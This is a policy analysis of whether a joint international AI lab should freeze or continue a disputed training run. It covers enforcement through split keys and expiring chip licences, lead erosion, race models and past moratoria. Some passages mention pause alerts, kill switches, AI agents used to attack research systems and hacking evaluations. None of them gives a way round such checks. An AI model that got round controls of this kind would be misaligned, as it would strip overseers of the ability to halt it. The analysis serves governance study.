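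OpenAI took longer than it should have to stop the first run. Under the procedure it had described in August, staff who received a top-priority alert were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In September the run failed to stop automatically, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped at all. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. This delay happened within one company under one management. A joint lab's order might have to pass from a council to a director and then to a data centre in another country, so the lab should rehearse a freeze.

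OpenAI told the Associated Press and other outlets that it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future. Before resuming, it used teams of AI agents to attack its research systems, then repaired the flaws they found. It also barred internet access during frontier training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research had found other flaws in OpenAI's systems in a separate review. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

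A company can judge for itself whether it has met its own conditions for resuming a run. In a deadlocked joint lab, the members who opposed the run might doubt the repairs, and the others might suspect them of changing the conditions. Members could avoid some of this by choosing the tests and the testers in advance. The 2026 pauses offer little guidance on a freeze that lasts for months, because in each case a single management was in control and wanted to resume.

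### Could members enforce a freeze against the host state?

The state that hosts the machines might ignore the freeze. Forethought's kill switches could halt the machines, but a host with enough time might repair or bypass them. Two other methods would make it harder for the host to resume or continue without the other members.

The lab could protect a saved checkpoint much as Forethought would protect the weights, by splitting the encryption key so that six of the nine members must agree to use it. In the standard method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the value at zero of a random polynomial of degree five, and each member gets a different point on the curve. Any six members can combine their points to recover the curve and therefore the key, but five points are consistent with every possible key.

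Split keys can keep a stopped run from restarting, but they can't stop one in progress, because the chips need the decrypted weights to train. They also can't prevent a restart if the host has kept an unencrypted copy. Some AI chips offer confidential computing, which shields a running program and its data from whoever operates the machine. That makes copying harder, although a state that physically holds the chips can spend a long time looking for a weakness.

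Expiring chip licences would allow members to freeze a training run already in progress. Each chip would slow down or stop when its digital licence ran out. If six of the nine members had to sign each renewal, a deadlock would freeze the run without anyone having to enter the data centre. The licence could allow a fixed number of calculations instead of a fixed number of days, so that the host couldn't extend it by resetting a clock.

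With a 30-day licence, the host could keep training for up to 30 days after the members had fallen out. A one-day licence would cut that to a day, but a fault in the signing system could then idle the whole cluster, which would cost $4.8 million a day in the example of 100,000 chips. A member could also cause such a fault deliberately, so the members would need several independent ways to deliver their signatures.

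Secret sharing is a mature technique that organisations already use to protect valuable keys, but it is much less tested as a way to guard a frontier model against one of the model's owners. Expiring licences for AI chips are still mainly a proposal, and every chip would need a part that could withstand tampering by a determined state. Even then, a host that had obtained the weights could move them to chips that don't require licences. For now, the two methods would probably delay a host rather than stop it. Members who wanted some work to continue during a deadlock would have to approve longer licences for it beforehand.

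## How much ground does a frozen lab lose to non-members?

The cost of leaving chips idle is the same whatever other developers do. But a freeze can also shorten the lab's lead, which is the time a rival would need to reach the lab's present capability. How much the lead shrinks depends on what developers outside the lab do during the freeze.

### Who else is still training?

The lab loses least if its members have banned frontier training outside the lab and can enforce the ban. Forethought's plan would impose such a ban on its members. It can't bind other countries, so it would offer those that stop training frontier models cheap, restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products and a promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty, in addition to the equity it reserves for them. Countries that refused would get no AI-related trade. If every country complied, rivals wouldn't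 advance during a freeze, so the lab would keep its whole lead however long its members argued.

Countries might not keep complying with the ban during a wide freeze, though. If the lab shut down its services, countries that had given up their own frontier models partly in return for access would lose that access, and some might start training again. The ban would also become harder to police as training got cheaper, because inspectors can find a giant data centre far more easily than a few machines in an office. PauseAI (2024), a campaign for a global halt to frontier training, warns that better chips and algorithms keep cutting the cost, and that a potentially superintelligent model might eventually take only a few thousand dollars to train.

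Where no such ban exists, rivals can keep training. A non-member may go ahead while an international body is deadlocked, as the United States has moved to do in seabed mining. The European lab EFAI would face this situation. It probably won't start at the frontier, so a freeze would put it further behind.

If members keep their own national programmes, some of the lab's council members are also its rivals. Suppose one of the four members who voted to stop has a programme three months behind the joint lab. A three-month freeze could let that programme catch up, especially if the member recalled its staff from the lab to work on it. The others couldn't tell whether that member had voted out of caution or ambition. A lab that allows national programmes could require members to pause comparable runs during a freeze, but it would then have to inspect those programmes.

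### How large are the gaps between developers?

The best available figures compare closed models, which developers keep on their own machines, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured the gap with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. An earlier estimate of its was three months.

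*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), looks only at hacking. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before it. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

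| Estimate | What the test covers | Gap between open and closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many general benchmarks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on a simulated network | Just under 7 months for the best open model |

AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so open-weight models seemed to be catching up, but that may not have lasted. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in hacking at six to seven months in October 2026, though its tests differ from AISI's.

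These figures all measure how long ago a closed model first reached the level of today's open ones. A joint lab's lead is the time a follower will need to reach the level of today's best model, which none of the figures measures. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from another index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, which matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model had by then reached 60, and nobody knows how long open models will take to gain the other nine points.

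The four-month lag that Epoch reports corresponds to eight points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart, so a follower that improved only as fast as OpenAI did between them would need twice the reported lag to catch up.

The comparison may also involve the wrong rivals. If a joint lab left out the leading American companies, its closest competitors would have closed models, which score very close to one another. In Epoch's table, GPT-5.5 scores 158.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2, and the margins of error overlap almost entirely. A lab at that level might lead by weeks, if it led at all. It could have stronger models that it hasn't released, but so could its rivals.

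Benchmarks also have problems. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest, which would make a four-month gap nearly eight months. The newsletter Interconnects objects that standard tests give models only simple tools, instead of the software that developers train them to use. The founders of a joint lab would do better to test their own models against their rivals' and plan for a range of possible leads.

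### How much of the lead is left after a freeze?

A rough calculation needs four quantities. Let *L* be the lead in months when the freeze begins, and *F* the length of the freeze. Rivals that kept up their usual pace would gain *F* months on the lab. But some of their progress may depend on the lab, because they copy its published methods or train on its models' answers. If that share is *s*, and it stops when the lab does, they gain only (1 − *s*)*F*. After restarting, the lab may also regain a share *r* of the lost months, so the remaining lead is

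*L* − (1 − *s* − *r*)*F*.

Suppose the lab leads by six months and freezes for three. Suppose also that a third of its rivals' progress depends on the lab, and that the lab can recover a sixth of the progress it misses. It then loses half a month of lead for every month of freeze, so it keeps 4.5 months of its lead. A 12-month freeze would use up the whole lead. These values, like those in the table, are invented.

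| Lead at the start | *s* | *r* | Left after a 3-month freeze | Freeze that uses up the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1/3 | 1/6 | 4.5 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 1/3 | 0 | 4 months | 9 months |
| 6 months | 0 | 1/6 | 3.5 months | 7.2 months |
| 6 months | 0 | 0 | 3 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | −1/4 | 0 | 2.25 months | 4.8 months |
| 4 months | 1/3 | 1/6 | 2.5 months | 8 months |
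| 1 month | 1/3 | 1/6 | None: half a month behind | 2 months |

A negative *s* means that rivals speed up because of the freeze, for instance by hiring the lab's bored engineers.

The length of the initial lead matters most, and it is also what members are most likely to dispute. A lab with a six-month lead would still be ahead after a three-month freeze in every row, but a lab with a one-month lead would not, even on fairly generous assumptions. OpenAI's two-week pause in summer 2026 would have shortened its lead by about a week at the first row's rates, and by two weeks if rivals had not depended on OpenAI at all.

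The 12 months in the first row are slightly misleading, because the lab regains its share *r* only after it restarts. During the freeze, its lead shrinks by two-thirds of a month each month and reaches zero after nine months. A rival could then pass the lab before the freeze ended. Members who fear that a rival will be the first to build something dangerous should therefore plan around nine months.

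The share *s* probably also falls over time, because rivals eventually finish copying the frozen lab's work. If *s* dropped from a third to zero after three months, the lead in the first row would last 8.4 months instead of 12, even counting what the lab later regains.

Researchers haven't measured *s*, but tests of the Chinese model Kimi K3 provide some indirect evidence. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found that it performed significantly below the latest frontier models at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* suggests that distillation, training one model on another's outputs, may explain the shortfall. A developer that relies on distillation can copy only what the leading models let users see, and companies restrict the models' most dangerous hacking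 abilities. If distillation is the explanation, rivals depend on a joint lab mainly through the models it has deployed. A freeze on training wouldn't affect what rivals can learn from those models for some time, as long as the lab's services stayed open.

The calculation would be irrelevant if a rival stole the frozen checkpoint. The rival would immediately have the lab's current capability and could continue training while the lab's members were still debating.

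### Would the lab take more risks with a smaller lead?

A lab that restarts with a rival close behind may feel pressure to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure as a race between several teams to build a powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. The winner's level of precaution is also its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a winner at 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

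A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team wins safely, each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader's precaution is *p*, the follower can catch up by lowering its own to *p* − Δ. Winning with that precaution would be worth *p* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*p*. These are equal at *p* = Δ/*e*, so the leader can set its precaution as high as that without giving the follower anything to gain by lowering its own.

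With a gap of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's precaution is 0.5. If a freeze halved the gap to 0.2, its precaution would fall to 0.25, and the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 75%. A freeze that members ordered for safety could therefore make the lab more reckless after it restarted. However, the gap in the model can't be converted into months, and the model leaves out anything the lab might learn or repair during the freeze. It gives a reason to worry that a freeze would raise the risk, but it can't be used to estimate by how much.

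The danger also grows with the number of teams. If enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend merging projects. A joint lab whose members all kept national programmes would add a team to the race without removing any.

In that model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the trade-off between safety and speed but allows for luck. In a race between two states, the one whose score is *k* ahead wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 98% of the time if *m* is 20.

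Races are usually more dangerous when luck matters less to who wins, because a small cut in safety then improves the chance of winning much more. If AI development depends heavily on lucky discoveries, losing a month or two does less harm to a frozen lab's chances, and the lab has less reason to rush afterwards.

The effect of a freeze also depends on what rivals know. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut back sharply on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities makes a race safer overall than private knowledge, except when the race is very decisive. A joint lab could hardly keep a freeze secret, since several governments would have voted on it. Publicity might do little harm if the lab had a large lead, but if its lead was small and the race decisive, a rival would learn that this was the time to speed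 up.

A narrower gap isn't always worse, though. Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe a model by Stafford and others in which the race unfolds over time. In that model, a larger gap increases the risk between very hostile rivals and reduces it between less hostile ones. A hostile state that is well behind presumably has more reason to gamble, so letting it catch up could make it more careful. Members would need to judge how hostile their rivals were to know whether a shrinking lead was dangerous.

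### Do rivals always exploit a pause?

Opponents of pauses often assume that rivals would speed up if one developer stopped. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has warned that if the United States stopped alone it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cited an announcement by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, of a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. The announcement is good evidence of Alibaba's ambition, but it doesn't establish that Alibaba would go faster if a competitor stopped.

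*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) discusses this warning and tests the assumption with another model, in which two states each either race or pause. A racing state is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both. Pausing removes that risk but slows a state down, though it may still win later.

In this model, the leader and the follower both choose whether to pause. A deadlocked lab must freeze under its rules, so only the follower has a choice. The table applies Roussel and colleagues' formula to that choice, assuming moderate technological uncertainty (0.2 on their scale). It shows how great the harm from a catastrophe must be, relative to the value of a safe win, before the follower would rather pause too.

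| Leader's capability gap | Winner's advantage | Follower pauses if a catastrophe costs at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 (winner takes all) | 2.35 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.57 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.80 |

A rival that is far behind is the hardest to persuade to pause, because pausing would almost guarantee that it lost. As it catches up, it has less to gain from recklessness and becomes more willing to stop. The frozen lab's lead might therefore start to shrink more slowly on its own, but that helps the lab little if the rival stops only after drawing level.

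The last row is more useful to a joint lab. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win, the follower pauses at about half the cost it would otherwise require. Sharing benefits with non-members, as Forethought proposes, could then reduce the ground lost during a freeze as well as make the lab more popular. The model comes from an unreviewed preprint, and each state in it chooses only once. A government would also act on its own estimate of the danger, which might be far lower than the lab's.

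*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) goes further and argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. The usual reason to race is that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. But a state about to gain one gives its enemies a reason to attack its data centres or steal its models. It might also lose control of a system stronger than any army, or the few people who controlled the system might become too powerful for democracy to restrain. States that understood this would prefer mutual restraint, and would race only if they expected others to.

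On the reading that fits this argument, their illustrative payoffs give a state 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. If the chance that the other side holds back is *q*, restraint has an expected payoff of 10*q* and racing 1 + *q*. Restraint is better whenever *q* exceeds one-ninth, so even poor verification would be enough. But if mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that the other side would hold back.

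Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. A state sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that its rival will build it if the state doesn't. If the state considers the rival's success as bad as losing control, it will go ahead. A freeze could put a non-member in this position if it expected the lab to restart soon.

The self-defeat argument is also much weaker for ordinary frontier models. A company that expects its next model to bring in revenue but no decisive military advantage has little reason to stop because a joint lab has. Founders should probably assume that commercial rivals will continue through a freeze, and treat restraint by governments near superintelligence as possible but uncertain. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 can't settle how much ground a frozen lab would lose, because they lasted weeks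 and researchers report the gaps between developers in months.

### Does progress speed up after a pause?

The value of *r* depends partly on which side is right in an older dispute about pauses in general. While a large training run is on hold, chipmakers keep improving chips and researchers elsewhere find better methods. Critics of pauses call this accumulated potential an overhang. They argue that developers will use it all at once when training resumes, so a pause only delays dangerous capabilities and makes them arrive more suddenly.

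Defenders of a pause reply that much of the potential wouldn't build up. Developers find out which methods work at large scale by trying them, and they buy fewer chips if they can't use them. On this view, a pause permanently delays a good deal of progress. PauseAI accepts that a badly designed pause can backfire, and proposes limits on publishing training algorithms and on improving chips. Those limits would also keep an overhang from growing.

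The critics' case is stronger for a single frozen lab than for a global pause, because everyone else would still be buying chips and running large experiments. After the freeze, the lab could use the chips and methods developed in the meantime to progress faster than it had before, but its rivals would have them too, so it wouldn't necessarily gain on anyone. To recover part of its lead, it would need something its rivals lacked, such as research its staff had done during the freeze or extra computing power that members had agreed to buy.

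Recovery would also be slow. If the lab progressed 10% faster than its rivals after restarting, it would take five months to regain the half month of lead in the first row of the invented example, and two and a half years to regain the full three months of the freeze.

How sudden the jump would be depends mainly on the length of the freeze. If better methods halve the cost of a given capability every year, as in the earlier illustration, the same budget goes about 19% further after a three-month freeze and twice as far after a year. A lab that resumed its old run would use little of this gain, while one that scrapped it for a larger run might use all of it. Members who feared a jump could limit the size of the first run after a long freeze and test the result before allowing a larger one, but the lab would then recover even less of its lead.

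## What is the case for a freeze as the default?

The main argument for a freeze is that it can be reversed. A lab that stops a safe run loses some money and some of its lead over competitors, but it can resume the run later. If it lets a dangerous run continue, it may cause harm that nobody can undo.

### What is waiting worth?

Economists first worked out the value of waiting by studying environmental decisions. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) criticised treating uncertain damage as certain. OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives a simplified version of their model. The owner of a forest can clear it for farming now, or keep it and decide later. The profits from farming are known but the value of the forest is not, and a cleared forest can't come back. By waiting, the owner finds out what the forest is worth and still has both choices.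 The quasi-option value is how much more waiting is worth than the better of the two final decisions available today, which are to clear the forest or to keep it for good.

The same reasoning applies to releasing a model's weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that release is worth 100 if the model is harmless and −300 if it is dangerous, with a 20% chance that it is dangerous. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. Never releasing it is worth 0, so releasing now is better if those are the only two options. But if a three-month test would show whether the model is dangerous, and the delay reduces the expected value by 10, the lab can wait and release the model only if it is harmless. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, and the quasi-option value is 50.

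The gain comes entirely from what members learn. If the test catches a share *t* of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm, waiting is worth 10 + 60*t*, which beats immediate release only if *t* is above one-sixth. If each month of delay loses as much value as before, even a perfect test isn't worth waiting for if it takes more than 18 months. This argument therefore doesn't support a freeze during which nobody tests anything.

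Few researchers have measured the value of waiting in practice, and their results differ. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting justified more conservation but mattered less than ordinary questions of valuation. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the cost of committing before learning more was over 75% of what respondents would pay on average.

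Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. A government that delays action on climate change avoids spending money it can't recover, but it allows more warming. A joint lab that waits might lose a lead that it never regains. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, complains that irreversibility is poorly defined, because time runs one way and every loss is in some sense permanent. Founders who use irreversibility to justify a freeze would need to specify which harms they mean. Released weights are an easy case. A half-finished training run is harder, because the lab can delete the checkpoint. The danger is what might happen before it does, such as a theft or an attack by the model on outside computers.

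### Should the most optimistic members decide?

In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use the case in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* to illustrate how, when any one of several people can act alone, the person who most overestimates the benefits decides for everyone.

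In their model, *N* agents all want what is best for everyone, and each estimates the value of an action with a random, unbiased error. If the true value *V* is negative, the chance that at least one agent acts is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*, where *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1 and a true value of −1, a lone agent acts wrongly 16% of the time. At least one of four agents does so about half the time, and at least one of nine does so 79% of the time.

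Continuation gives a single member this power if the lab requires unanimity, because one supporter can defeat every motion to stop. With a six-vote threshold, four members would have to make the same mistake, which happens only 4% of the time under the same assumptions. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a strong argument against combining unanimity with continuation, but a weak one against continuation in the invented lab of nine.

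The problem also arises in reverse. If work freezes unless every member agrees to continue, one pessimist can stop a run that would do good, and this happens 79% of the time when the run's true value is +1. Bostrom and colleagues treat vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example of this reversed problem. The case for a freeze is still stronger because wrongly going ahead is usually harder to undo than wrongly stopping.

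They also concede that past acts of defiance may have done more good than harm. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most of his colleagues would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its reply on this concession. But Ellsberg exposed what a government had hidden, and his example probably has little bearing on four governments that keep a training run going against the wishes of five.

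### Who should have to win the vote?

Supporters of a freeze can also argue that whoever wants to add a risk should have to persuade the others. People outside the member states would share the danger without a vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a case in which two of the three agents able to act favour acting, while almost all of the millions affected oppose it. A joint lab can't consult everyone affected, but requiring six votes to proceed instead of four gives outsiders a little protection.

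How much protection a freeze gives depends on how often members are wrong. Suppose each of the nine judges a run correctly with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and six votes are needed for a decision. Under a freeze, a dangerous run proceeds only if at least six members misjudge it, which has a probability equal to the sum of C(9, *k*) × 0.3^*k* × 0.7^(9 − *k*) for *k* from 6 to 9, or 2.5%. Under continuation, six votes are needed to stop the run, so it proceeds if at least four members misjudge it, and the chance is 27%. The lab wrongly stops a safe run 27% of the time under a freeze and 2.5% of the time under continuation.

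The next table shows how the errors under a freeze change with the threshold. For continuation, the two right-hand columns change places.

| Votes needed for any decision | Dangerous run proceeds | Safe run stops |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 27% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 54% |
| 9 | Under 0.01% | 96% |

To choose a default, members must weigh the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that a run is dangerous before anyone votes, *H* the harm if a dangerous run proceeds, and *C* the cost of wrongly stopping a safe one. The expected loss is 0.025*pH* + 0.27(1 − *p*)*C* under a freeze and 0.27*pH* + 0.025(1 − *p*)*C* under continuation. A freeze is better when

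*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

If one run in a hundred is dangerous, a freeze is the better default only if the harm would be more than 99 times the cost of a wrongful stop. If that cost is $144 million, as in the earlier illustration of 30 idle days, the harm would have to exceed about $14 billion. If one run in ten is dangerous, the threshold falls to about $1.3 billion. A serious cyberattack or the theft of a very capable model might plausibly do that much damage. For an ordinary model with a small chance of modest harm, continuing is the better default.

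The condition does not depend on the members' accuracy, because safe and dangerous runs are equally likely to end in deadlock (24.5% of the time). But a vote of five to four in favour of proceeding is 7/3 times as likely for a safe run as for a dangerous one, so halting after such a vote makes sense only if *pH* is more than 7/3 times (1 − *p*)*C*. When the ratio of *pH* to (1 − *p*)*C* is between 3/7 and 7/3, a simple majority does better than either default. Bostrom and colleagues also find, in a model with five agents, that majority voting comes close to the best possible result. A member could therefore accept that a freeze is better than continuation and still prefer to lower the threshold.

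The calculation probably overstates the benefit of a freeze, because members would read the same test results and consult many of the same experts. If all nine relied on one report that was right 70% of the time, they would always vote together, and a dangerous run would proceed 30% of the time under either default. If they did this in half of all cases and judged independently in the rest, a dangerous run would proceed 16% of the time under a freeze and 29% under continuation. The condition for preferring a freeze stays the same, but the default matters half as often. Members who want the full protection of a freeze would need their own evaluators.

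Members might also vote against their own judgement, even if they all want the same outcome. Under a freeze, one member's vote makes a difference only if exactly five of the other eight vote to proceed. A member that thinks the run dangerous can reason that, in this case, five members have judged it safe and only four, including itself, dangerous. If the two errors are equally bad, so that *pH* = (1 − *p*)*C*, it should vote to proceed. If every member always reasoned this way, the votes would give no information about whether the run is safe, so in equilibrium a member that thinks the run dangerous votes to proceed about one time in ten. This raises the chance that a dangerous run proceeds from 2.5% to 7%, and lowers the chance that a safe run stops from 27% to 20%.

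### What happened to two long freezes?

The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982, by 25 to 7 with five abstentions, to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Because changing the limits takes three-quarters of the votes cast, the ban was hard to adopt and has been hard to lift.

The members had planned to review the zero limits by 1990, but the moratorium outlasted that date by decades. In 2018 Japan proposed to resume commercial whaling and lost by 41 votes to 27. It needed 51 of those 68 votes, but it would have lost under majority rule too, so the freeze didn't depend on a blocking minority that year. Japan left the commission on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day, though it gave up hunting in the Antarctic. Norway had already resumed in 1993 without leaving, because the convention exempts a member that formally objects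 to a rule.

Commercial whaling has shrunk enormously and some whale populations have recovered, though not only because of the moratorium. The commission had already protected humpbacks, for example, in the 1960s. Losing a dissatisfied member would be more serious for a joint lab than it was for the whaling commission. When Japan left, it moved its whaling to its own waters, but a state that left an AI lab might take researchers and know-how with it and become a competitor.

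The European Union's freeze on new genetically modified crops began without a formal decision. The EU approved none between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would hold up approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing genetically modified products. Together they had 30 of the 87 votes in the council of ministers, and 26 were enough to block an approval.

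Under the written rules, the default was approval. If ministers reached no decision within three months, the European Commission was supposed to adopt its own proposal. For years it held back, so in practice the default was a freeze. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. A year later, the Commission approved an insect-resistant sweetcorn after ministers had deadlocked over it.

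The complaint may have hastened the end of the freeze, but the new labelling and tracing rules had also taken effect a month earlier. The WTO panel did not rule until 2006, when it found that the moratorium had caused undue delay but did not decide whether the crops were safe. The end of the freeze did not change European farming much. More than a decade later, the only such crop that EU farmers grew commercially was a maize approved in 1998.

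Economists have used option value to judge whether the EU was right to wait. *Biodiversity versus transgenic sugar beet* considers a beet that tolerates weedkiller. The moratorium cost about €169 million a year in lost benefits, but it was correct if households valued the possible irreversible damage at an average of €1 or more a year. *Irreversible costs and benefits of transgenic crops* (2005) gives less support for waiting. It estimates that member states could accept irreversible environmental costs of up to €50 to €212 per hectare of the beet a year, and argues that the real costs would probably not be higher. Those limits are 27% to 80% of the crop's reversible benefits, so in some countries the benefits had to be nearly four times the irreversible costs to justify going ahead at once.

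A much shorter freeze went better. In mid-1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines for resuming. Agreement was easier for them than it would be among nine governments because they shared a profession and had a fairly specific problem, but they had also decided at the start what would end the freeze.

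### Could four members keep a run frozen for good?

In the invented lab, four members can block a run for reasons unrelated to safety, such as winning concessions elsewhere. Founders can't remove this power without lowering the threshold, but they can make it harder to abuse. They could require objectors to say, when the freeze begins, which test result would change their votes, and the lab would then run that test. A government that cared only about a budget dispute would find it awkward to name such a result. The five EU governments named a condition, and approvals resumed soon after the EU met it, although some of the five still opposed the sweetcorn.

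A freeze can also become permanent without anyone intending it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) warns that a brief moratorium on AI could become a lasting ban, or that governments could extend it indefinitely. At each deadline, the immediate risk of going ahead may feel larger than the distant benefit, so decision-makers postpone again. He expects competition to prevent this in most cases, and worries more about cases where a single developer dominates or an international body has broad discretion over timing.

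Founders face a trade-off because rivals cut into the lab's lead while it is frozen but also give its members a reason to end the freeze. If the members have banned all outside training, as Hausenloy and colleagues propose, they face no outside pressure to decide.

Compulsory votes at fixed intervals would help, provided that members have something new to consider. If they voted on the run every three months and judged it independently each time, a safe run would almost certainly win approval within four votes, but the chance of approving a dangerous run would rise from 2.5% on one vote to 9.7% over four. Supporters could keep asking until enough members made a mistake. Each new vote should therefore follow a new test or a change to the model, and the lab should have a deadline for producing one.

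### What does delay cost the public?

A freeze would leave the lab's chips idle and shrink its lead. Bostrom considers the harm to everyone else, and argues that the world without superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) isn't safe either. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that such a system might cure. At that rate, about five million people would die during a 30-day delay.

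In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average, and a successful superintelligence raises this to 1,400. Launching it immediately increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. That holds for any risk below 97%. But developers can also wait while the system becomes safer, and the best delay depends on how fast the risk falls. The next table gives some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

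| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

In Bostrom's model, waiting stops being worthwhile roughly when another year would lower the risk of catastrophe by less than 2.5 percentage points, because about 2.5% of people would die in that year. The model counts only people alive today, so it gives no weight to the loss of all future generations. The mathematician Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom cautions that his analysis doesn't imply a particular policy.

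These numbers matter little for most freezes a joint lab would face. Stopping one run delays a cure only if that run would have led to it and no other developer would find it as soon. If the run is for an ordinary frontier model, the public loses much less, perhaps a few months' use of a better research tool. The argument becomes serious if the lab is close to superintelligence and has no rivals, because a deadlock would then delay the whole technology.

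Even so, the table gives some support to a freeze. At an initial risk of 20%, a delay of several months or more is best if safety work makes reasonable progress. If it makes none, the lab should launch at once, however many members are worried. (The exception is a risk so close to certainty that the model recommends never launching.)

One objection is that researchers can't make advanced models safe without advanced models to study. Bostrom partly agrees. He expects safety work to speed up once researchers can study the real system, then slow down as they solve the easier problems. One of his scenarios assumes that the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year and 5% a year for the five years after that. An initial risk of 20% would fall to about 14% after 3.6 months and 10% after another year, but would still be about 8% five years later. With that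 starting risk, the best pause is 1.3 years. The rates are assumptions, but the pattern seems plausible, and it favours a freeze that begins when the model is complete and ends before members run out of useful tests.

A freeze halfway through training is harder to defend on these grounds. Researchers could study only the partly trained checkpoint, which might not yet have the ability that members were arguing about. If it doesn't, they won't learn during the freeze whether the finished model would be dangerous, though they could still improve the lab's security.

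## What is the case for letting training continue?

A half-finished model may lack the ability that members are arguing about, so finishing the run could settle the argument. Supporters of continuing also point out that rivals keep training and that staff and investors won't wait forever. At the invented rates used earlier, a 60-day freeze would shorten the lab's lead by about a month. Supporters add that a few governments shouldn't be able to stop what the others have paid for. The strength of these arguments depends on whether the lab is finishing a run, starting a new one or keeping a model in service.

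### What exactly continues?

Finishing a run that members have already approved is the easiest kind of continuation to defend, because the lab is carrying out an earlier decision. Suppose the nine members of the invented lab approved a run by six votes to three. Under a freeze, a disputed run needs six votes again, so it halts if one supporter changes its mind. Under continuation, stopping the run takes six votes, so three supporters must change their minds. A state that committed money after the first vote has good reason to prefer continuation, because under a freeze any of the run's supporters could threaten to switch sides unless it received a concession.

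The best reason to favour the four members who want to proceed is that six members once voted yes. Without that vote, the complaint about a minority veto would be much weaker, because letting training continue would only give the veto to those four instead.

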